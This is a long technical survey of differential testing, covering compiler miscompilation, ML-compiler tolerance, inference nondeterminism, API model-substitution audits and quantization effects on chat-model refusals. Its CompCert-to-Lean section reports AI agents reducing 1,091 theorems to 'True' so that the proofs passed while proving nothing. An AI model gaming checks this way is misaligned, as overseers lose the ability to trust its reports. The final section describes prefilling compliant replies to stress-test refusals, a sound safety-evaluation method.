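|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | 0 | 49 | 17 | 13 | 79 |
| LLVM | 10 | 75 | 74 | 43 | 202 |

About three quarters of the classified GCC errors were in the middle end. LLVM's errors were more spread out, probably because it was a younger compiler. Csmith was designed to test the middle end, so the zero in the first row is weak evidence that GCC's front end had no errors. *RVISmith*, which tests how compilers handle vector instructions on RISC-V processors, also found that most non-crash errors involved optimization.

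A wrong safety check, the most common cause of these errors, affected how GCC handled comparisons such as `x / 10 != 3`. Division is slow, so GCC tries to avoid it. The quotient is 3 only when x is between 30 and 39, so GCC can test this instead:

```text
x / 10 != 3    becomes    (x - 30) > 9          /* unsigned */
x / a  != b    becomes    (x - a*b) > (a - 1)   /* the general rule */
```

Unsigned arithmetic turns a negative result into a large positive one. If x is 25, the subtraction gives −5, which becomes 4,294,967,291. This is greater than 9, so the answer is still right.

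Before the rewrite, GCC checks whether the new constants would overflow. If they would, the comparison may always have the same answer, and GCC doesn't need to compute it. For example, a 32-bit x divided by a billion can never be 10. But GCC's check detected overflows that did not exist, so it replaced `(x / -1) != 1` with 0, although the right answer is 1 for many values of x, including 0.

Comparing compilers is a good way to find errors like this. Another compiler is unlikely to have the same mistake in the same check, and the wrong value can easily reach the checksum.

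### Common-mode failure

A common-mode failure is a fault that every variant shares, so they all give the same wrong answer. Comparison works only if such failures are rare. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for analysing imaginary radar tracks, and each program ran on a million random tests.

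If failures were independent, two programs that each fail on one test in 1,000 would fail together on about one in a million. The students' programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. Brilliant and Knight, who wrote an appendix to the report, say they initially thought comparison would be a dangerous way to test critical software.

They became less pessimistic after looking at the individual faults. Two faults very rarely caused identical failures on exactly the same inputs. More often, they gave the same wrong output on some inputs, but each also caused failures of its own. Suppose that a fault affects a share *f* of the tests, and that in a share *s* of those cases every other version gives the same wrong output. A comparison then reveals the fault in a share

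*f* × (1 − *s*)

of all tests. If *f* is 1 in 1,000 and *s* is 90%, this is 1 in 10,000. The comparison takes ten times as long to find the fault, which may not matter much when a machine runs the tests. The fault stays hidden for good only if *s* is 100%.

Yang and colleagues knew about this experiment, but saw no sign of shared failures among unrelated C compilers. They acknowledge that they could notice two compilers sharing a wrong answer only if a third disagreed, so they would have missed an error shared by every compiler.

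Their explanation, that compilers use different intermediate representations, does not cover errors in other parts of the compiler and does not apply to compilers that share an optimizer. For example, many compilers use LLVM, so comparing two of them may not reveal an error in LLVM's middle end.

Separate teams can also interpret the language in the same way. *The Strict Aliasing Situation is Pretty Bad* gives an example built around a function like this:

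```c
struct pair { int first; int second; };

int set_both(struct pair *a, struct pair *b) {
    b->second = 1;
    a->first = 0;
    return b->second;
}
```

The rest of the program sets `a` one integer further along in memory than `b`, so `a->first` and `b->second` are the same location. Clang and GCC both print 0 without optimization and 1 at -O2. Both treat the program as invalid because it breaks their rules about which pointers may refer to the same memory. Comparing the two compilers at the same optimization level shows no difference. If both teams had misread the standard, a tester would see a discrepancy only by comparing optimization levels.

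### Missing features and invisible properties

A comparison cannot find an error in a feature that the tests never use. Besides floating-point numbers and the other omissions already described, Csmith does not test very long names or variadic functions, which accept a varying number of arguments. The Clang error that Orion exposed by deleting calls to `abort` came from a test that Csmith would not have generated, because the test used a variadic function.

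Comparing outputs also misses problems that do not affect the output, such as slow code. To find missed optimizations, a tester has to compare something else. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier method, which looks for dead code that one compiler removes and another keeps. They also examined 34 inefficiencies reported by earlier studies and judged that only 11 would slow a program down much. Those 11 were six of the seven from real programs and five of the 27 from synthetic ones. Synthetic programs may therefore be a poor guide to which inefficiencies matter.

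Undefined behaviour can also let a compiler legally remove a security check, as happened in Google's Native Client. Csmith's programs avoid undefined behaviour, so they cannot reveal this problem. Comparing builds of the real program could reveal the missing check, but only if one build keeps it and the tester tries an input that the check should block.

### What code coverage shows

Yang and colleagues expected random programs to reach parts of the compilers that the existing tests did not. They measured how much of each compiler's code ran during its own test suite, then added 10,000 Csmith programs.

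| | Lines | Functions | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC, own tests | 75.13% | 82.23% | 46.26% |
| GCC, with random programs | 75.58% | 82.41% | 47.11% |
| Clang, own tests | 74.54% | 72.90% | 59.22% |
| Clang, with random programs | 74.69% | 72.95% | 59.48% |

No figure rose by even one percentage point, which the researchers call a negative result. Their best guess is that these measures are too shallow, since Csmith did find errors that the test suites had missed. The GCC division error makes this plausible, because many tests can run the line that checks for overflow without using one of the constants for which the check fails. Measuring which values or sequences of branches the tests cover might show what Csmith adds.

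Coverage is still useful for finding code that the tests never run. Even with the random programs, about a quarter of GCC's lines and more than half of its branches never ran, so these tests could not have exposed an error there. GapForge's results suggest that targeting such lines is worthwhile.

### Do the errors matter?

An error that only a nonsensical program triggers may never affect anyone. Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated this in *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, using 45 miscompilation errors that LLVM's developers had already fixed. Fuzzers (random testing tools such as Csmith and Orion) had found 27 of them, users had reported ten, and the verification tool Alive had found eight.

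For each error, the researchers took the compiler versions from just before and just after the fix. They used both to compile 309 Debian Linux packages, which total more than 10 million lines of code. If the two compiled copies of a package contained different machine code, the researchers ran the package's own tests on each.

| Who or what found the errors | Errors | Errors that changed any package | Share of package builds changed | Test failures |
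|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers | 27 | 12 | 6% | 1 |
| Users | 10 | 2 | 2% | 1 |
| Alive | 8 | 2 | 7% | 0 |

The failures were in zsh, a command shell, and LevelDB, a database. In an extra experiment with SQLite, a database with very thorough tests, one error that Csmith had found caused another failure, but the compiler had miscompiled the test code, not SQLite itself. The researchers also inspected some of the changed machine code by hand. Many of the changes were harmless, and the rest would cause trouble only in very specific circumstances.

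Marcozzi and colleagues conclude that miscompilations in a mature compiler seldom affect ordinary software, but that those found by fuzzers matter at least as much as those reported by users. The second finding is surprising because every user-reported miscompilation had already affected a real program. They suggest that developers have already fixed the errors that common code triggers, leaving only rare cases.

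The comparison between fuzzers and users is fairly weak evidence, because two of the 27 errors found by fuzzers account for 329 of the 477 changed builds. A different sample could easily have given another result. The main finding, that failures are rare, depends on how good the packages' tests are. In the 39 packages where the researchers could measure this, the median test suite ran 47% of the program's statements. They did not measure effects on speed or security, and they note that attackers could use a miscompilation to create a backdoor.

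The study also casts some doubt on whether severity labels show which errors matter. The four errors that LLVM's developers had labelled release-blocking changed only 0.8% of package builds, while those with the lowest label changed 3%.

The eight Csmith errors that application developers later ran into are consistent with these results. A typical error is unlikely to break any particular program, but a huge number of programs depend on the same few compilers. Debian alone has more than 30,000 packages, so an error that affects none of the 309 in the study may still affect someone. Eight is a conservative count, because it includes only reports that compiler developers explicitly marked as duplicates.

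### A compiler with a proof

Some software, such as flight controls, cannot tolerate even rare errors. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces does what the source program requires. The proof leaves out some parts of the compiler, including the parser and the assembler.

Csmith exposed six errors in CompCert's unproved front end that silently produced wrong code. One of them affected this function:

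```c
int bar(unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }
```

The result of `1 && x` is a signed 0 or 1, so the function should always return 1, but the version CompCert compiled returned 0. Two other errors came from a mistaken assumption in the proof. CompCert's description of PowerPC processors omitted the 16-bit limit on one instruction's offset, and the compiler generated an offset of −44,432, which does not fit. The assembler caught the error.

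CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. Yang and colleagues spent about six CPU-years (one processor running for six years) testing CompCert, and by early 2011 Csmith could no longer find wrong code in the development version. Csmith never found middle-end errors in CompCert, though it found them in every other compiler. Testing cannot show that no errors remain, but this difference is good evidence that the proof worked.

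Proofs have taken a lot of work, however. The first verified version of CompCert took about three person-years. CompCert also optimizes less than GCC. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 29 small programs ran in about 20% less time when compiled with GCC than with CompCert.

### Proving one compilation at a time

Translation validation keeps the ordinary compiler and tries to prove that each result is correct. Alive2, the successor to Alive, does this for LLVM's middle end by comparing a function before and after optimization.

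The two versions don't have to be equivalent, because a compiler may replace undefined behaviour with anything. Lopes and Regehr, in *Alive2 Part 1*, give this example:

```text
before:  return x / y
after:   if y is 0, return 8888; otherwise return x / y
```

This is a valid change, because dividing by zero is undefined in the original. The reverse change would be wrong, because it would make a well-defined program undefined. Let *P*(*x*) be the set of results that the original may give on input *x*, and *T*(*x*) the set that the new version may give. The change is valid if

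*T*(*x*) ⊆ *P*(*x*) for every *x*.

The new version is then a refinement of the original. Alive2 turns both versions into logical formulas, and an automatic solver searches for an input that breaks this rule. Alive2 reports any such input it finds as a counterexample. It considers every input, whereas comparing outputs covers only the inputs that the tester tries. Comparing outputs also requires another variant that gives the right answer, while Alive2 needs only a formal description of what LLVM's instructions mean.

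Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran their tool, Alive2, on LLVM's own unit tests and found 47 new errors, 28 of which developers had fixed by publication. LLVM had been passing these tests because they used crude checks. For instance, a test of replacing division with a shift might check only that the optimized code contains a shift.

Some errors came from the description of LLVM's intermediate representation. It did not make clear what happens when an instruction that chooses between two values has "poison", LLVM's marker for a meaningless result, as an input. There were at least five possible interpretations, and different parts of LLVM used different ones, which caused LLVM to miscompile real programs.

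Alive2 also misses some errors. It checks one function at a time, so it cannot check inlining. It examines only a limited number of loop iterations, so it can miss an error that appears in a later one. Its solver may run out of time on difficult arithmetic. It cannot catch a faulty optimization unless it is given code that triggers the fault. It also does not check the compiler's front and back ends, which Csmith programs test along with the rest of the compiler.

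Language models may remove some of these limits. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Trivet, which breaks a proof into small steps, completes the routine ones and uses a language model to fill in the rest. Lean, a program that checks proofs, then accepts or rejects the result, so the language model's mistakes cannot pass as proofs. Of 148 changes, Trivet proved all 74 valid ones correct and found counterexamples to 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Alive2 ran out of time on ten of the valid changes. Trivet can also prove that a change is correct for integers of any width and for some kinds of loop, however many times they run.

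### Planted faults

Most compilers still depend on testing, but in *Finding Wrong-Code Bugs in the Wild*, Regehr says it is unclear how much more a developer should trust a compiler when comparisons of its builds reveal no problems. Nobody can count the errors that a comparison missed, but a tester can estimate the number by planting faults in the compiler, running the comparison and counting how many of the tests reveal each fault.

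Wang and colleagues did this while checking a copy of CompCert. CompCert's proofs were written for a system called Rocq. One expert directed AI agents that rewrote the compiler and its proofs in Lean in about six weeks. Successful builds did not show that the copy was faithful. An early review found that the agents had reduced 1,091 theorems to the statement "True", so proving them established nothing about the compiler. Even a complete proof shows only that the copy satisfies its own definitions, which might differ from CompCert's.

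The researchers therefore compared the two compilers on 22,062 tests. The results differed on 37, but none of the differences came from a mistake in the copy. Two of these tests involved undefined behaviour, and the other 35 passed structs to code compiled by GCC, which expects them in different places.

They considered equal output weak evidence, because a badly copied optimization may still produce correct code. So they also compared the intermediate code after each of nine stages, and it was identical for all 18,807 programs they could compare at -O2. To confirm that this check could detect a mistake, they planted faults in the copy and ran 180 programs with each fault.

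| Compiler pass | Planted fault | Programs that revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant propagation | Leaves out a simplification of conditions | 27 (15%) |
| Removal of repeated calculations | Forgets every value loaded from memory after any write | 39 (22%) |
| Dead-code removal | Keeps useless writes to memory | 43 (24%) |
| Creation of intermediate code | Uses ≥ instead of > in a rule about branches | 55 (31%) |
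| Inlining | Misjudges which functions have only one call | 70 (39%) |
| Removal of unused definitions | Keeps all of them | 72 (40%) |
| Renumbering of instructions | Uses a different order | 179 (99%) |

The check detected every fault in the table, and always at the right stage. If a fault shows up in a share *d* of programs, the chance that *n* independent programs all miss it is

(1 − *d*)^*n*.

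Twenty programs would miss the hardest fault in the table (*d* = 15%) about 4% of the time, and 18,807 programs would almost certainly catch it. But real errors can be much rarer. LLVM 2.8 miscompiled only about two Csmith programs in a million, and 18,807 programs would miss an error that rare about 96% of the time. Results on planted faults are a good guide only to real faults that are about as easy to trigger.

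These figures also come from comparing intermediate code, which is much more sensitive than comparing outputs. The faults in the first three rows only weaken an optimization, so the compiled programs still print the right answers, and comparing outputs would have missed all three faults on every program. A tester would need to plant faults that produce wrong code and count how often the output changes to estimate how many miscompilations an output comparison misses.

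Planted faults also cannot make up for gaps in the tests. The 22,062 tests rarely used variadic functions or function pointers, so a fault in how the copy handles them could easily go unnoticed. The two compilers also share a parser and an assembler, so a fault in either would affect both compilers in the same way.

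## How are results compared when correct answers need not be identical?

A Csmith program has one correct checksum, so testers can compare outputs exactly. Exact comparison doesn't work for the software that trains and runs language models, because that software mostly uses floating-point numbers, and two correct programs can give slightly different results. So the tester has to decide how large a difference counts as a fault.

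### Why the order of addition matters

A floating-point number keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from an AI company, explains the consequences using a format with three decimal digits. In this format, 1230 + 23.4 is 1250, because the exact answer, 1253.4, does not fit. With three numbers, the total can depend on which two the computer adds first:

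```text
(1230 + 4) + 4  =  1230 + 4  =  1230     /* 1234 rounds to 1230 */
1230 + (4 + 4)  =  1230 + 8  =  1240     /* 1238 rounds to 1240 */
```

Neither total indicates a fault, because the computer rounded correctly at every step. Real formats keep more digits but have the same problem. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

Language models compute many long sums. A chip splits each sum into parts that it can add at the same time, and the best split depends on the hardware, the compiler and the amount of data. Different splits can lead to different rounding errors, so an exact comparison would often show a difference when nothing is wrong.

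### Numerical tolerance

Testers therefore allow a numerical tolerance, the largest difference that they will ignore. A common rule accepts a result *a* if it is close enough to the reference's result *b*:

|*a* − *b*| ≤ *A* + *R* × |*b*|

*A* is a fixed allowance and *R* is a share of the reference's result. Suppose *A* is 0 and the reference result is 1240. If *R* is 0.1%, the allowance is 1.24, so the other correct total, 1230, causes a false alarm. If *R* is 1%, the allowance is 12.4 and 1230 passes. But if a faulty compiler left out both 4s, the total would also be 1230 and would pass.

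A fixed allowance alone is no better, because the numbers vary so much in size. Thinking Machines multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The results differed by up to 1,669. This difference was only rounding, because each result was a sum of 4,096 products, some as large as a million. An allowance of 2,000 would accept the difference, but would hide almost any fault in a calculation with small numbers. Thinking Machines warns against simply raising the allowance when a test fails.

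### Google's XLA compiler

XLA translates machine-learning programs into code for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google looks for miscompilations by XLA. The compiler's most important optimization, fusion, merges several operations into one piece of code so that intermediate results can stay in the chip's fast memory. The fused code works through the data in small tiles. A mistake in this process often produces wrong numbers without an error message. Such mistakes still get through even though one pass of XLA's ordinary test suite involves more than a million test runs.

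Cano and colleagues first wrote a random program generator, partly inspired by Csmith, but small artificial programs rarely resemble real models. Google already had a better source of tests in an automatic tuner that runs every day. The tuner takes heavily used fusions from real workloads and tries many tile sizes to find the fastest. Cano and colleagues added a check that each candidate's output matches that of the compiler's default configuration within a strict tolerance. They also try different compiler flags. The check adds almost no computation, because the tuner has to run the code anyway.

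This method, like comparing optimization levels, misses faults that every configuration shares. A fault in a configuration that nobody uses yet can still matter, because a later version of the compiler could make that configuration the default.

### Tracing a difference to one operation

When a whole model gives wrong results, it is hard to identify the cause from the final output. In a sample of about 200,000 programs from Google's data centres, more than 40% had over 10,000 instructions. Cano and colleagues' tool therefore splits the program into pieces, mostly single fusions, and tests each piece separately.

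Each piece needs valid inputs. Random numbers might ask for the square root of a negative number. The result, "not a number", is not equal even to itself, so two correct versions appear to differ. Infinity can have the opposite effect, because two infinite results count as equal even if a fault produced one of them. Such inputs cause much the same trouble as undefined behaviour in C. The tool avoids them by working backwards from the output, as in this example:

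```text
y = 1 / sqrt(x - 5)

division:      sqrt(x - 5) must not be 0
square root:   x - 5 must be greater than 0
subtraction:   x must be greater than 5
```

It then chooses random values of x above 5. It also restricts the inputs of a long sum to a narrower range so that the total does not overflow. Some models use infinity deliberately, for example to mask part of the input, so a separate analysis checks whether an infinite result was intentional.

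The tool runs each piece on a TPU and compares the result with an unfused version on the same hardware. If they differ, it also compares the result with a slower reference program on an ordinary processor. A piece passes if it matches either one. This reduces false alarms, but a fault that also affects the unfused version can go undetected. The reference program imitates the TPU's harmless peculiarities, such as approximating logarithms and turning extremely small numbers into 0, so the tolerance does not have to allow for them.

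### A fault that disappears under inspection

One faulty fusion was supposed to calculate a rounding error:

```text
q = x rounded to 16 bits
r = x - q
```

If x is 0.1, r should be about 0.00002. But the compiler kept the values in 32-bit registers and skipped the rounding, so q equaled x and r was always 0. A fixed tolerance of 0.0001 would have missed this error. The tool instead ranks suspect fusions by relative error, and this one came first, with an error of 100%.

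The usual way to inspect a fusion is to save its intermediate values to the chip's main memory, which splits the fusion. Here, saving q in 16 bits performed the missing rounding, so the fault disappeared. Splitting a fusion also changes how the compiler uses memory and registers, which can hide other faults. Cano and colleagues therefore leave the code intact. Their tool pauses the chip at the start of the fusion, steps through it and reads the intermediate values from the registers. They found that q was unrounded, and forcing the rounding in that one fusion fixed the problem.

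### Results at Google

The project has led to fixes for more than 142 bugs, and another 103 fixes are under way. AI agents found and fixed some of them, and other agents checked the work before a person approved it. In one bug the agents found, writing to position 5 of a list also overwrote position 261 because the compiler used an 8-bit counter, which starts again after 256 values.

Two faults that the daily tuning checks found also caused problems for customers. In the first, a compiler update made a fusion overwrite partial sums instead of adding to them, and a customer's evaluation metrics fell by a factor of 100. The checks had flagged the fault a few days earlier, but the team had not yet fixed it. The second fault made a customer's search system lose about 30% of its top-ranked results. The team had prioritized the warning and a fix was already on its way, so they could restore the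 results quickly. These two cases are better evidence that the bugs matter than the total of 142 bugs, since many of those might never have affected a real model.

In the early tests, false alarms far outnumbered real bugs. The team put as much work into removing false alarms as into finding bugs. Cano and colleagues now say that "even a 5% false-positive rate is fatal to developer adoption", apparently meaning that 5% of the reports are wrong. They base this on experience rather than measurement, but their limit is much stricter than the 29% at which Regehr and colleagues expected developers to lose interest.

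### One model on several kinds of hardware

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and says it has "strict equivalence standards" for them. Three faults still made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). One fault sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour.

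The other two affected how Claude chose its next token, the word or piece of a word that a model adds at each step. A wrong setting on the TPU servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should be rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third fault was a miscompilation in XLA. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic's own account, traces it back to December 2024, when some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers. These steps could give different results for which token was most likely, and that token sometimes dropped out. Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 as part of a change meant to improve token selection. Removing it exposed an error in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The error affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

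A Thai character in an English answer is obviously wrong, so a tester can look for it without a reference, and Anthropic added a test for this. When the most likely token is missing, the error is harder to notice because the second most likely one often makes sense too. The three faults also had different symptoms on different hardware, which made users' complaints confusing. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and more places to run them, but the published standard for equivalence has no numerical threshold.

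InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a later problem that comparing hardware would not have caught. Three changes to Anthropic's coding tool made it worse, while the model's weights and API (the interface through which other programs use the model) stayed the same. To catch it, a tester would have had to compare versions of the whole tool.

### Why the same prompt can get different replies

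A model normally chooses its next token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always takes the most likely token. Its replies to the same prompt should then be identical, but Thinking Machines got 80 different replies when it asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. After that, 992 said he was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Both are correct, so an exact comparison would have raised a false alarm.

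The cause is the batch size, the number of requests the server handles together, which changes with demand. The software may add numbers in a different order for each batch size. A tiny rounding difference can reverse the order of two almost equally likely tokens, and every later token then depends on the changed text. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations to use the same order for every batch size, which made all 1,000 replies identical. In a separate speed test, the fixed order increased the time from 26 to 42 seconds.

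The serving programs vLLM and SGLang now have modes intended to prevent this variation. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested these modes by changing the batch size, how the server divided a long prompt and whether it reused earlier work. They required the model's scores for every possible next token to match exactly. vLLM's mode passed every test with one Llama model, but both programs had mismatches with a Gemma model. Their own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons. However, they point out that a system can meet this requirement while giving the same wrong answer every time.

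Exact matching also requires the same hardware and software. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, compare a provider's tokens with those from a trusted copy when the two may run on different chips. Both use the same random seed, the starting value for a random number generator, so they add the same random noise to each token's score and choose the token with the highest total. More than 98% of tokens then match. When they don't, the test measures how far apart the two tokens' totals are in the trusted copy:

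difference = total for the copy's token − total for the provider's token

A rounding difference should matter only when two totals are almost equal, so a large gap suggests a fault. The researchers average the gaps over many tokens and set the threshold from runs on hardware they trust. The method can reliably detect a 4-bit copy of a model from 300 tokens. But when they trusted two kinds of Nvidia chip for one Qwen model, the normal range widened and a small change in sampling temperature was harder to detect.

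### Moonshot's checks on other providers

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and other companies run them for customers. Users noticed that some providers' versions were worse at calling tools, such as a search engine. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to a provider and checks whether the model calls a tool on the same requests as it does on Moonshot's own API. The similarity score is

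*F*₁ = 2*B* / (2*B* + *D*),

where *B* is the number of requests on which both call a tool and *D* is the number on which only one does.

Moonshot set the threshold by running its own API several times and measuring how much the score varied. This null comparison shows how much difference comes from noise alone.

| Model | Official API, average | Official API, lowest | Threshold | Providers below it in November 2025 |
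|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking | 76% | 75.81% | 73% | NovitaAI (72.22%), Chutes (68.10%) |
| K2 0905 | 84% | 82.71% | 80% | Groq (69.52%), Nebius (50.60%) |

Without the null comparison, a score of 76% would look like a serious fault. The thresholds, about three points below the lowest official scores, are a judgement rather than the result of a statistical test. NovitaAI's K2 Thinking missed its threshold by less than a point, so its score is much weaker evidence of a fault than Nebius's 50.60%.

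A second check, which needs no reference, measures the share of tool calls that have the required format. All of Groq's calls did, even though Groq failed the first check. Google's version of K2 Thinking passed the first check, but only 86% of its calls had the required format.

A provider can score low without having changed the weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's first attempt to run K2 0905, which produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's API. The main cause was that vLLM left out a marker telling the model to start its reply. It also inserted stray text into some prompts and rejected some usable tool calls. Fixing the prompts raised valid calls to 1,007 and the similarity score to 83.57%, close to the official API's agreement with itself. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's API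 has extra software that prevents these, so the reference is a whole service rather than the model alone.

Moonshot AI has since broadened its checks. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six. The first confirms that the provider uses the right settings, and the rest cover images, tool calls, programming and long mathematical answers, which can expose faults that short tests miss. Running the full set takes about 15 hours on two large servers. Moonshot gives its own scores on three of the tests as a reference, but no pass marks.

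### Is an API serving the model it names?

Customers may also suspect that a provider has secretly substituted a cheaper model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many replies from an API with replies from a copy of the published weights. They measure the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which both have the same character. The distance between the two models is then

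*S*(reference, reference) + *S*(API, API) − 2 × *S*(reference, API),

where each *S* is the average similarity between replies from the two sources named. If both sources serve the same model, the expected distance is 0. To find out how far it can stray by chance, a tester can mix all the replies together, split them at random into two groups and measure the distance again, many times.

Gao and colleagues set the threshold so that each comparison would wrongly flag an API serving the genuine model at most 1% of the time. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit copies as legitimate, so an API failed only if it differed from both. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 API versions of Llama models failed. A failure shows that the replies differ but not whether they are worse, and the size of the difference was only moderately related to changes in accuracy on a programming test.

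A pass is also limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the same test to unofficial resellers, notes that the result covers only the replies sampled. A provider can also substitute a cheaper model for some requests. In an experiment in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test flagged an API that did this for 20% of requests about as often as it would flag an API that made no substitutions. Different serving software could also cause false results.

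For each prompt, the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks one reply from the API among many from a local copy of the model, typically 100, by how likely the copy is to produce each one. If the API serves the same model as the copy, every rank should be equally common over many prompts, so the test checks for ranks that are too common or too rare.

Honest providers can fail these tests because they use different temperatures, add their own system prompts or discourage repetition. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for this. It measures how surprising each reply is to a local copy of the named model:

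*z* = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

It first finds the temperature at which the replies' *z* values balance out around 0, because an honest provider's settings tend to shift all the replies together. It then counts the replies with *z* above 3. To set the threshold for this count, the researchers simulated audits of 16 to 19 honest configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that only 5% of audits exceeded, then used the highest of these counts.

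API-TAIL's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 real services that appeared honest. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings. The two older tests, with thresholds set to accept the same honest configurations, detected none of the 10% substitutions in the settings where the researchers compared them. But API-TAIL failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model, running on its developer's own platform, and doubling the requests to 400 did not help.

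## Can a quantized model be checked against its original?

Someone who downloads a quantized model already knows that its weights differ from the original's and wants to know whether the difference matters, whereas a customer testing an API wants to know whether it runs the advertised model. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that the chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command. Whoever makes the copy usually checks that it is still capable but assumes, without testing, that it still refuses the same requests.

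### What 4-bit rounding changes

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so 4-bit quantization replaces each weight with one of 16 allowed values. A common method splits the weights into groups of 64 and spaces the allowed values evenly over each group's range. Suppose that the weights in one group run from −0.30 to 0.45:

```text
step between values:   0.75 / 15 = 0.05
allowed values:        -0.30, -0.25, -0.20, ..., 0.40, 0.45
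original weight:       0.12
stored weight:         0.10
rounding error:        -0.02
```

The file also has to store the step and the lowest value for each group. At 16 bits each, these add half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" copy uses 4.5 bits per weight. An 8-bit copy has 256 allowed values, which shrinks the step in this example to about 0.003. Kaya gives the size of the 4-bit errors for two models, where they were typically about 9% of the size of the weights.

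People quantize a model to save memory, not to change which requests it refuses, so the original is a natural reference. Unlike a correct compiler optimization, however, rounding the weights changes every calculation slightly, so some replies are bound to change. The tester has to work out whether the different replies amount to a change in behaviour.

### Why one changed reply proves little

Kaya first measured how much replies change under 8-bit quantization, which should barely change the model. He made 8-bit copies of three small chat models and gave each copy and its original the same 562 harmful requests. He supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and had the model continue from there, because refusals are weakest at that point. Another language model, the judge, then labelled each reply by whether it provided what the request asked for.

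| Model | 8-bit replies identical to the original's | Churn | Shift in harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 9.6% | +0.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 10.1% | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 3.0% | −1.2 points |

Churn is the share of prompts whose label differs between the two models, in either direction. The shift is the difference between their overall rates, and none of these three shifts was distinguishable from zero. For Qwen2.5-3B, about 54 labels changed, roughly 29 towards harm and 25 away from it. A tester who looked only for prompts that the original refused and the copy complied with could collect about 29 alarming examples, even though the two models' overall rates were not distinguishably different.

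The copies' small errors matter because many decisions are close. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, studied this in reward models, which score replies so that a developer can pick the better one. Let *m* be the difference between two replies' scores in the original, and σ the typical amount by which quantization disturbs that difference. If the disturbance follows a bell curve centred on zero, the chance that the model changes its preference is

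Φ(−|*m*| / σ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. This is 50% for a tie, 16% when the gap is one σ and about 2% when it is two. The formula overestimated the number of changes in all 30 combinations of model and format that the researchers tested, but it was right about where they occur. Between 89% and 100% of the changed decisions had gaps smaller than two σ.

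One of these models changed 119 of its 2,985 decisions when quantized to 4 bits. Sixty changes were worse and 59 were better, so accuracy fell only from 88.41% to 88.38%. Churn was much lower in larger models. With simple rounding, it fell from 12.3% in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 1.6% in one with 8 billion.

Random disturbances like these push decisions both ways. A different account of quantization, which *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) summarises and Kaya attributes to Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, has the new margin as roughly

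*m*′ = *c* × *m* + *b*,

with *c* usually below 1. Suppose that *m* is how strongly a model favours refusing over complying. Multiplying by *c* weakens every preference but reverses none. Adding *b* moves all the close decisions in the same direction, which produces a shift as well as churn. Wu and colleagues reported that this formula predicted how often decisions changed in 16 language models. *Sirius-Tiamat* fitted it to a much smaller model and predicted the rate to within 1.3 points. A tester interested in safety mainly wants to find cases where *b* is large, and churn alone can't reveal them.

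### Comparing the two models prompt by prompt

Kaya's clearest result came from a second test, in which the models received 400 prompts that disguise harmful requests and had to begin their own replies. This is how the labels for Llama-3.2-3B compare:

| | 4-bit copy complies | 4-bit copy does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original complies** | 126 | 54 | 180 |
| **Original does not** | 13 | 207 | 220 |
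| **Total** | 139 | 261 | 400 |

The original complied with 45% of the prompts and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%. Let *b* now be the number of prompts on which only the original complied, *c* the number on which only the copy did, and *N* the number of prompts:

```text
shift = (c - b) / N = (13 - 54) / 400 = -10.3 points
churn = (c + b) / N = (13 + 54) / 400 =  16.8%
```

The other 333 prompts got the same label from both models, so they don't show which model complies more. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 67 prompts whose labels differ. If quantization had no overall effect, each of the 67 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 54 to 13 would occur about once in two million tries.

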